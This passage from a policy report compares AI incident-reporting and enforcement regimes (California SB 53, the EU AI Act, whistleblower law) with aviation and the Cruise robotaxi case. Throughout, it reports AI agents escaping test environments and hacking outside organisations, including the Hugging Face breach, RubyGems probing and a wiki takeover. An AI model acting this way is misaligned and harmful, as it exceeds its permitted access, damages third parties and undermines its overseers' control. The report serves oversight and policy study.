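As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a fine under any of the three state laws. New York and Illinois can't impose one until their acts take effect in January 2027. California has been able to since the start of 2026, but has not announced a lawsuit seeking one under SB 53's penalty section.

The state can collect an SB 53 fine only by suing, and lawsuits are normally public, so the lack of public news is better evidence about fines than about incident reports, which are secret by law. Bonta could still have investigated a company quietly or settled with it before filing a case.

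The state may have only until February 2027 to seek a fine under SB 53 over the February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The law sets no deadline for suing, but California generally gives the state one year to sue over a statutory penalty. If that limit applies, the year could run from the model's release in February, unless a court decided it began later. The unfair competition law allows four years.

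In January, Bonta sent a cease-and-desist letter to Elon Musk's xAI because its chatbot, Grok, was generating sexual images of people without their consent. This was his best-known AI case early in the year, and it was unrelated to SB 53.

### The investigation of OpenAI

By early September Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said he was also watching whether AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). SB 53 isn't on that list, but Shopifreaks, an e-commerce news site, was summarising a POLITICO report and may have shortened the list.

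At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. It covered the breach and other cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). That week, he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

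These powers let the Attorney General demand information that a company has left out of what it sends OES, which has no equivalent power under SB 53. Companies may not answer quickly, however. When Bonta sued in November, his office said that OpenAI had still not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI denied stonewalling and said it had briefed the office several times.

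Bonta also has some leverage over OpenAI that he doesn't have over its competitors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and he spent a year and a half examining its restructuring plans. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had secured concessions ensuring the company would prioritise safety. Shopifreaks describes a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If OpenAI broke that agreement, Bonta could presumably try to enforce it without relying on SB 53.

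### What does California's lawsuit rest on?

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He claims that the company broke the unfair competition law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

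California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks court orders, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The remedies listed there do not include SB 53's $1 million fine.

Bonta likely made this choice for several reasons. OES had already concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The unfair competition law isn't limited to statements about catastrophic risk, and it lets Bonta ask for changes to OpenAI's testing. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

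The fines would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted only the 80 or so times that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents, the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would face a combined maximum of about $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each person misled by a safety claim, and a million people were misled, the combined maximum would be $5 billion. The court would probably impose much less than that, since it must consider how serious the misconduct was and what each defendant can afford.

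The nuisance claim is less certain. Local governments in California used this theory against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but a judge rejected it in a case against opioid makers in 2021. OpenAI can argue that the breach harmed one company and a few other organisations, not the wider public. The state says that similar attacks could reach power grids and hospitals, and this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

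The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reports. If discovery supports that accusation, or shows that OpenAI broke its own framework, Bonta might be able to add claims under SB 53 or the whistleblower laws.

OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer has found. But pointing to other offenders is rarely a defence, and Bonta had already said he was looking at Anthropic too. No court had ruled on either of his claims by early December.

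### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach, according to Myrow. Such a demand doesn't require the company to hand anything over, but it makes destroying the records much riskier and keeps later lawsuits possible. At least one other official may have subpoenaed the company before Bonta did, judging by the headline of Grande (2026), *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

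The Associated Press reports that at least eight states have also sued OpenAI over harm to its chatbot's users. Those cases concern children's safety and dangerous advice, so they would probably have gone ahead without the breach or any frontier AI law.

The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, which Myrow warns could take years. The commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually has to obtain an order against the company and can then seek fines if the company violates the order.

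## How does the European Union handle the same problems?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine an AI developer for a first offence, which the Federal Trade Commission generally can't. The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that make general-purpose models. It receives their incident reports, runs a reporting channel for insiders and investigates violations. California divides this work between its Office of Emergency Services and its Attorney General.

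### Which companies does the AI Act cover?

The duty to report incidents applies to providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A provider is a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Systemic risk means a risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is looser than catastrophic risk in the American laws, since the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial cost.

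The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, and a provider can argue that its model is an exception. There is no revenue test, so a start-up with a qualifying model and almost no revenue has the same reporting duty as Google.

The Act also does more than California's law to show outsiders who is covered. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and the Commission must publish a list of the models. The Commission's guidelines also address when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself, which SB 53 leaves open. As a rule of thumb, it does if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

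### What counts as a serious incident?

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results, which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes from Article 3(49):

1. a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
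4. serious harm to property or the environment.

In the EU, a single death is enough to make an incident serious, and nobody has to show that the model deceived its developer. An autonomous cyberattack that cost hospitals $900 million but injured nobody would almost certainly count as serious harm to property, though California's rules might not cover it.

The definition is vague and may be too narrow. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the Act for leaving many of its terms vague or undefined. "Serious" harm to property, for example, could mean a thousand euros or a million. The definition also refers to an AI system, meaning a finished product such as a chatbot, but the reporting duty for advanced models concerns the underlying model. And it doesn't mention cyberattacks, so an attack that copied a company's files without damaging anything might not qualify.

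Article 55 requires a provider to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the article as requiring these reports "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year.

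### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify how many days count as undue delay. For that, most companies look to a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set four deadlines for a company's first report:

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
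| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

(The law firm BCLP, in BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the two-day and five-day limits as timelines in the Act. They come from the Code.)

The time limit starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances.

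The rule in the second row of the table fills the gap on cyberattacks and covers a case that the American laws miss. A developer that discovers on 1 March that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights must report the theft to the AI Office by 6 March, even if nobody has been hurt.

The first report must cover:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
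- which model was involved, and what material shows its involvement;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks. As it learns more, it must add an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved and keep its records for at least five years.

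This is roughly the two-stage system that Arnold and Llerena want for the American states. It also avoids the main weakness of a short deadline. A company can say in its first report that it doesn't yet know something, but it must supply the answer later, whereas amending a report is optional in all three states.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the sources that signatories must monitor for incidents, including media reports, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also give users and companies that build on the model a clear way to report problems.

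The Code shares a weakness with the American laws. It doesn't require a separate report on a near miss, such as an agent that escapes its test environment but does no damage. The Code treats near misses as background to a report on something worse, or as a possible reason to update the *Model Report*, the risk assessment that a signatory gives the AI Office before releasing a model. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* also criticizes the Code for leaving the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. The deadlines are precise, but they depend on undefined terms such as "serious".

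In November 2025 the Commission published a form for incident reports, according to MLex (2025). The Commission says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal reserves judgement on whether this will hold in practice.

### What binds a company that didn't sign?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, xAI (which she calls X) signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules, and Meta refused to sign any of the Code.

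Meta must still obey Article 55. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Meta would have to persuade the Commission that its own methods were adequate, and it would have no fixed deadline for its reports. It might argue that three weeks was reasonable for a cyberattack, but the Commission could point out that Meta's competitors had agreed to five days.

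Signing the Code doesn't make it law. If OpenAI reported an attack on the seventh day, it would have broken the Code, but the Commission could fine it only for violating the Act. The missed deadline would be good evidence of undue delay, which the Act prohibits. The Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine, so signing may lead to a smaller one.

### Did OpenAI report the Hugging Face breach?

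OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their models' attacks before the public found out, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Under the Code, OpenAI's written report was due by 26 July at the latest, five days after the company announced that its models were responsible. The Commission hasn't published the date it received the report.

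OpenAI has been less forthcoming about other incidents. Independent security researchers say its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI says the agents did harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no incident report.

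Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says the Act required that report, but the public evidence doesn't establish this. If the agents only tried to break in, it is hard to identify any serious harm they caused. Euractiv is more careful and notes that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported to the Commission that its agents had taken over a German website in the spring. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents to the site, a wiki for developers that the agents used as a noticeboard. On 7 September the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, and ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) took him to mean a report about the wiki. Euractiv, 11 days later, said OpenAI never reported that incident. Regnier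 wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so he may have meant the one about the Hugging Face incident. Euractiv's version seems more likely because it covers each incident separately.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, and the vague definition makes a narrow reading easy. But Europeans at least know which of these incidents the company reported, because the Commission tells journalists when they ask.

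### Does the Act apply to models still in testing?

Most of the incidents of 2026 happened during tests, and Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", by which lawmakers presumably meant planned trials. An agent that breaks out of a laboratory and into a real company is arguably operating in real-world conditions, but its developer did not plan for it to do so.

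The Commission reads its powers broadly. It told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Regnier said the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say current rules don't apply to research, testing or development.

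Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no consensus. He said the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. That supports the narrow reading. But the Act also requires a company to assess a model's risks before release, so it would be odd if it didn't cover the period when the company does this.

The Hugging Face breach may have been easier to classify as reportable than the next one will be. Arnold and Llerena describe the attackers as GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, "unreleased" model, which implies that the first was already on the market. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that it had no obligation to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

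SB 53 is clearer on this point, since its incident rules cover unreleased models. Those rules did not cover the breach because it was not one of the kinds of incident they list. The European rules do list that kind of incident, but they may not apply to the model.

### How does EU law protect whistleblowers?

The AI Act relies on the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive instead of setting its own whistleblower rules. Article 87 has applied the directive to reports of violations of the Act since 2 August 2026. Member states implement directives through national laws, so a whistleblower in France, for example, relies mainly on French law.

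The Directive protects far more people than SB 53 does. It covers employees, the self-employed, contractors, subcontractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees. It also covers former staff, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation because of the whistleblower's report. To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information reported was true and fell within the Directive's scope.

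If the safety evaluator, the payroll employee and the outside tester from the earlier example worked with the same developer in Dublin instead of San Francisco, EU law would protect all three for reporting that the company had hidden a serious incident. In California, the tester had no protection for reporting anything.

The Directive protects reports of breaches, including likely future breaches and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. It has no separate category for dangers, so a report of a danger that breaks no law is harder to protect. This gap matters less than it would in California, because the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If the company planned to release, without adequate safeguards, a model that gives expert help with nerve agents, the payroll employee could reasonably believe that the release would violate that duty.

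An employee may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. Member states must encourage people to try the internal channel first where it is likely to work and they don't fear retaliation, but can't make them do so. Companies with at least 50 workers must have such a channel. As Ganz and Koch note, whoever receives the report has seven days to acknowledge it and three months to provide feedback. (An outside authority can take six months in justified cases.)

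The Directive protects someone who goes public, for example by telling a newspaper, if they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time. They can also go public at once if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would probably retaliate or do nothing. None of the American laws clearly protects going public. The Directive still wouldn't protect all the criticism Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to be free to make when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, because it covers disclosures about breaches of law, not about the general direction of the industry.

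Under the Directive, once an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had good reasons for its actions. In California, by contrast, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the harm. Companies can't use a contract to remove the Directive's protections, and an employee who reveals a trade secret in a proper report has acted lawfully.

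### Where protection depends on national law

Each country decides how much compensation a victim of retaliation can receive, how heavily to fine the employer, and whether its authorities and companies must accept anonymous reports. People who report anonymously are still protected if someone later identifies them. Some national statutes, such as Germany's, list the laws they cover. Until legislators add the AI Act to such a list, an employer could argue that a report about the Act falls outside the statute. That argument might succeed, because courts generally don't let one private party enforce a directive directly against another.

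A more serious problem is that most staff at the leading companies work in the United States, usually under American contracts, and a European court is unlikely to get an engineer in San Francisco their job back. California's section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of federal, state or local law, so an engineer who told the AI Office that the company had violated only the AI Act would probably have no protection at home.

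The Code could help such people because it applies to a company rather than a country's workforce. Its signs of a healthy "risk culture" include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against any worker who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the worker reasonably believes to be true. But these are examples of good practice, and the Code gives a dismissed engineer no right to sue.

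### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened its own online channel for insiders in November 2025, more than eight months before the Directive began to protect people who report violations of the AI Act. Engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a model provider can use it in any official EU language. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), they can stay anonymous while they follow a report's progress and answer questions through a secure inbox. Ganz and Koch advised the Office on the channel.

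Anonymity is probably the best protection available to staff in America. Unlike a legal remedy, it works the same way there as in the EU. But it has limits, since someone who reports on a test that only six people saw is much easier to identify.

People outside the industry have fewer options. The Office has a separate complaints tool for the public, but according to Help Net Security it doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider through a third channel. If an agent attacks a company that isn't the developer's customer, that company has no formal channel of its own, though it can email the Office. In California, by contrast, anyone can report an incident through OES's portal.

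### How large are the fines?

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the ceiling is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. (News reports sometimes mention fines of 7 per cent, but those are for banned uses of AI.)

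In the earlier example, such a company gained about $3.8 million by skipping a week of promised testing, and no fine under SB 53 could have deterred it. Under Article 101, even a 1 per cent chance of paying the maximum fine would mean an expected fine of $6 million, as would a 10 per cent chance of paying a tenth of the maximum. The second case is more realistic because the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate.

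The Commission can impose the fine itself, but it must first give the company a chance to respond. Once fined, the company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so it cannot fine a company for a careful and honest mistake. California's good-faith exception has much the same effect.

Companies also face fines for ignoring a formal request for information or answering it with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", in the words of Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The word "incomplete" makes this stricter than SB 53, under which a company may be safer saying nothing than telling only part of the truth.

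The AI Act's penalty for false statements covers only what a company tells the Commission. The Act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks. If a company claimed on its website that 30 people monitored its models when only four did, the Commission could fine it for repeating the figure in answer to a formal request, but national consumer authorities would handle the website claim. California can fine a large developer for either statement if it concerns catastrophic risk.

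### What has the Commission done since August 2026?

Besides fining companies, the Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also interview company staff, and has added 38 people to the AI Office to monitor companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The AI Omnibus amendments that Brussels passed this summer postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports, but didn't delay these powers.

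The Commission first used them on 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of formal requests for information. In one, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and post-release monitoring. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin relays the Euronews account but couldn't verify it independently. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, hasn't named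 the companies, but she said the requests cover whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

That is a reasonable start for ten weeks' work, but requests for information are a preliminary step. By mid-October the Commission had announced no fines and no orders to restrict a model. Soares reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote that such requests were not enough to enforce the Act. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, thinks a provider can get around such an order by saying that it has shut down one model and switched to another.

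### How does it compare with the American laws?

The EU's incident reporting scheme is better designed. It covers thefts and cyberattacks even when they hurt nobody, and it requires companies to explain afterwards what went wrong. It is also the only one of these schemes known to have produced a report on the Hugging Face breach. The EU also has stronger protection for contractors and stronger fines.

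The EU's rules give the public less information than California's. The frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 requires are public, while the European Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California also requires regular summaries of the risks of internal use, which have no direct equivalent in the AI Act. If the narrow reading of the testing exclusion is right, those summaries cover the period that EU law leaves out.

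The EU also has to enforce its rules against companies whose offices, staff and computers are mostly in another country. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export controls got in the way, and that an unnamed EU official admitted this could happen again. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July. A large fine on OpenAI would probably bring a similar response.

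California's Attorney General has no such problem, since OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but can seek only much smaller fines under SB 53. Cooperation could help both sides. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU that sign a confidentiality agreement. Under such an agreement, American officials could learn from the Commission about an incident in California that their own laws didn't require anyone to report.

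## What do other industries show about reports, insiders and false statements?

None of the frontier AI laws has been in force long enough to show whether it works. Aviation, carmaking, data protection and finance have used similar tools for longer (fifty years in aviation), so their successes and failures are the best evidence available.

### How aviation gets people to report their own mistakes

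In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had had a similar near miss that autumn. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says United shared the warning only inside the company. AOPA, a US pilots' association, says United reported the incident but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) didn't know what to do with the information.

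The FAA started a reporting programme in spring 1975. An early FAA form promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days, with exceptions that included crimes, accidents and gross negligence. But pilots were still reporting to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA recognised that this would discourage reporting, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, and asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

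The terms are now stricter on the pilot. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), someone who breaks an aviation rule and reports it to NASA won't be fined or have their licence suspended if:

1. they broke the rule by accident;
2. the event involved no crime, no aviation accident and no sign that they are unfit to do the job;
3. the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years;
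4. they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The FAA can still record a violation that it learns about some other way, but it gives up the penalty.

Each form has a strip at the top with the reporter's name. NASA stamps the strip and sends it back as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It removes identifying details from the rest of the form and destroys the original. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement. NASA's analysts include retired controllers and active and retired pilots, but NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The FAA says there has never been a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

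The system excludes accidents and crimes. If NASA receives a report about either, it forwards the report to the authorities with the sender's name attached. A pilot therefore can't use the system to escape punishment for a crash, and most of the reports NASA collects are about near misses and hazards.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023, an average of 408 per working day. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. From 1976 to the end of 2023, ASRS received more than two million reports and NASA sent out 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Many of the alerts concern small things. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather.

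It is hard to say how many crashes this has prevented, because there is no similar country without such a system to compare. The reports also aren't a representative sample of what goes wrong, since a pilot who has just broken a rule has more reason to file one than a pilot who only noticed a hazard. The strongest evidence for the bargain is that people keep filing reports.

Expert readers are cheap by the standards of the AI industry. InvestigateWest's *Aviation safety reports reveal frequent safety problems at airports, in sky* describes a team of about ten part-time specialists whose funding had been flat since 1997. (The article is several years old.)

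### When nobody acts on the reports

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. A voluntary safety reporting system had recorded 15,214 occasions when helicopters and commercial aircraft came close to each other near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, FlightGlobal reports. The FAA could have looked at this data at any time.

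The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents, concluded that the FAA had not analysed such data sufficiently or acted on it in time. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the FAA did not act on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators who had raised concerns. The FAA had received reports of thousands of close encounters but mostly reviewed them one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. An NTSB investigator told the board that FAA staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad.

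This is a warning for California, where OES doesn't have to act on the reports it reviews. ASRS has the same limitation, since NASA can pass on what it learns but can't make anyone fix the problem.

The collision at New York's LaGuardia Airport in March 2026, in which a jet hit a fire truck on the runway and both pilots died, is weaker evidence of neglect. *'Please do something'* (Ellis and Hicken, 2026) found that ASRS had received at least a dozen reports about hazards there in the previous two years. A pilot had written the previous summer that controllers were "pushing the line". That warning looks clearer in hindsight than it would have at the time. Regulators had not necessarily verified the reports, and a dozen in two years from one of the busiest airports would not have stood out, because reports of near misses are common around the country.

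People can also learn to ignore warnings when there are too many. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, describes automatic alerts that warn controllers when two aircraft may be about to collide. According to research, 81 to 87 per cent of these are nuisance alerts. The alerts look and sound the same however serious the conflict is, and the NTSB wants the FAA to change this. A state that widened its definition of an AI incident would face a similar problem, and could reduce it by asking developers to grade each report by severity.

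### Why learning and punishment pull apart

A useful report of a near miss explains exactly what the writer did wrong, and a prosecutor would want the same details. Somebody who expects a prosecutor to read the report will therefore write less, or ask a lawyer to write it. But if officials promised never to punish anyone who reported, a reckless operator could escape punishment by filing a report.

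American aviation divides this work among three agencies. NASA collects reports of near misses and can't punish anyone. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't fine anyone. The FAA makes and enforces the rules, and has to prove its cases without NASA's reports. In the Reagan National case, the FAA looked through its own data for violations and missed the pattern, which suggests why the division matters.

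The American AI laws do much less to separate receiving reports from enforcing the law. An incident report will always reach the enforcer in Illinois and may reach it in California and New York. None of the three acts appears to forbid using the report as evidence against the company that filed it. In the EU, the European Commission both receives reports and imposes fines. A careful lawyer would therefore tell a developer to report on time but include only what the law requires.

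States could copy part of the aviation bargain by waiving their own fines for accidental violations that a company reports promptly and fully. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests combining reporting with safe harbours or other incentives, because some evidence shows low compliance even with compulsory systems, such as the one for reactions to vaccines. But a waiver would help an AI company less than it helps a pilot. Pilots mainly fear losing their licences, which the FAA controls. A developer probably fears lawsuits and bad publicity more than the fine, and California can't waive those.

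Anonymity also works less well for frontier developers than for pilots who report to NASA. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a state can't hide which developer filed a report by removing its name. Restricting what officials may do with the report would protect the developer better.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different incentive. Developers would report harms, near misses and dangerous capabilities, and would receive other developers' safety information only if they contributed their own. Commercially sensitive details about how they build models would go only to governments. This could suit an industry with few companies, because a weakness in one model may exist in its competitors'. The California report notes, for example, that techniques for getting round one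 language model's safeguards often work on others. But a company ahead in safety research might prefer to keep its lead.

Kolt and colleagues also say that a government body needs secure systems, technical expertise, independence, and the authority and resources to respond before it can use such reports. They call this combination a new "muscle" for governments. In aviation, people with experience as pilots or air traffic controllers read the reports. A state agency has to outbid AI companies to hire people with equivalent experience in AI.

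Aviation produces so many similar events that a fault in a chart or a runway marking shows up in report after report. Frontier AI produces far fewer, and a new model may fail in ways that the last one didn't, so officials will learn less from counting incidents. But an agency that received eighty reports a year could study each one. The NTSB may therefore be a better precedent for AI than ASRS. Its year-long investigation of the Reagan National collision produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations, and it didn't have to agree with the FAA in advance about which questions to ask.

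The California report advises starting with a narrow list of reportable harms and widening it later, because broad criteria can bring in so many reports that the important ones are missed. ASRS instead invited anyone to report anything that looked unsafe, but it is voluntary and had the staff to screen the reports. A state could reasonably keep mandatory reporting narrow and also run a much broader voluntary channel, provided that someone qualified read the reports.

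### Cruise: how an incomplete report became a crime

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Cruise had to report this crash within one day, and it filed a report on 3 October. Cruise had already given the agency a video that included what happened after the impact, according to the consent order that NHTSA published. But the written report left out the dragging, and so did a second report, NHTSA said when it announced the consent order.

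California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had played the video to officials over a poor internet connection, without mentioning the dragging. The firm said the evidence it reviewed didn't establish that anyone meant to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

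| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| NHTSA (federal) | $1.5 million civil penalty, a corrective action plan and quarterly meetings |
| Department of Justice (federal) | $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred if Cruise met the terms |
| Department of Motor Vehicles (California) | Loss of its permits to run cars without a driver |
| Public Utilities Commission (California) | $112,500 penalty |

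The fines of about $2.1 million were trivial for General Motors, and losing the permits hurt far more. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Fortune, 2024). Almost a year later, when NHTSA announced its penalty, Cruise still hadn't said when its robotaxi service would resume (Motor Authority, 2024). General Motors gave up on the business that December, though high costs and strong competition also contributed.

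No American state licenses frontier AI models in this way. In California, an AI company that filed an equally incomplete report would keep selling its models while the Attorney General decided whether to sue. The Cruise case is good evidence that companies take a regulator seriously when it can stop their business, but it provides little evidence that a fine of about $1 million has the same effect. This fits the earlier calculation about deterrence.

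The case also shows the value of specifying what a report must contain. According to Engadget's *GM's Cruise fined $1.5 million for omitting details*, NHTSA's order required an account of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise therefore clearly violated it by leaving out that its car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. California's AI law requires a "short and plain statement" of a critical safety incident. A developer that disclosed a model's escape but not what the model did next could argue that it had met this requirement. The state would have to show that the omission made the statement materially misleading about catastrophic risk.

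Officials in the Cruise case also had the advantage that the crash happened on a public street, where there were witnesses, police and an ambulance crew. When an AI agent misbehaves on a company's own computers, there may be no outside witness, so a regulator is much less likely to notice that a report is incomplete.

### Uber and the 72-hour rule

Only the company was penalized for Cruise's false report, but in Uber's case prosecutors prosecuted an individual, chief security officer Joe Sullivan. In November 2016, Sullivan learned that hackers had stolen data on about 57 million riders and drivers. Ten days earlier, he had testified under oath to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating Uber's security after a previous breach.

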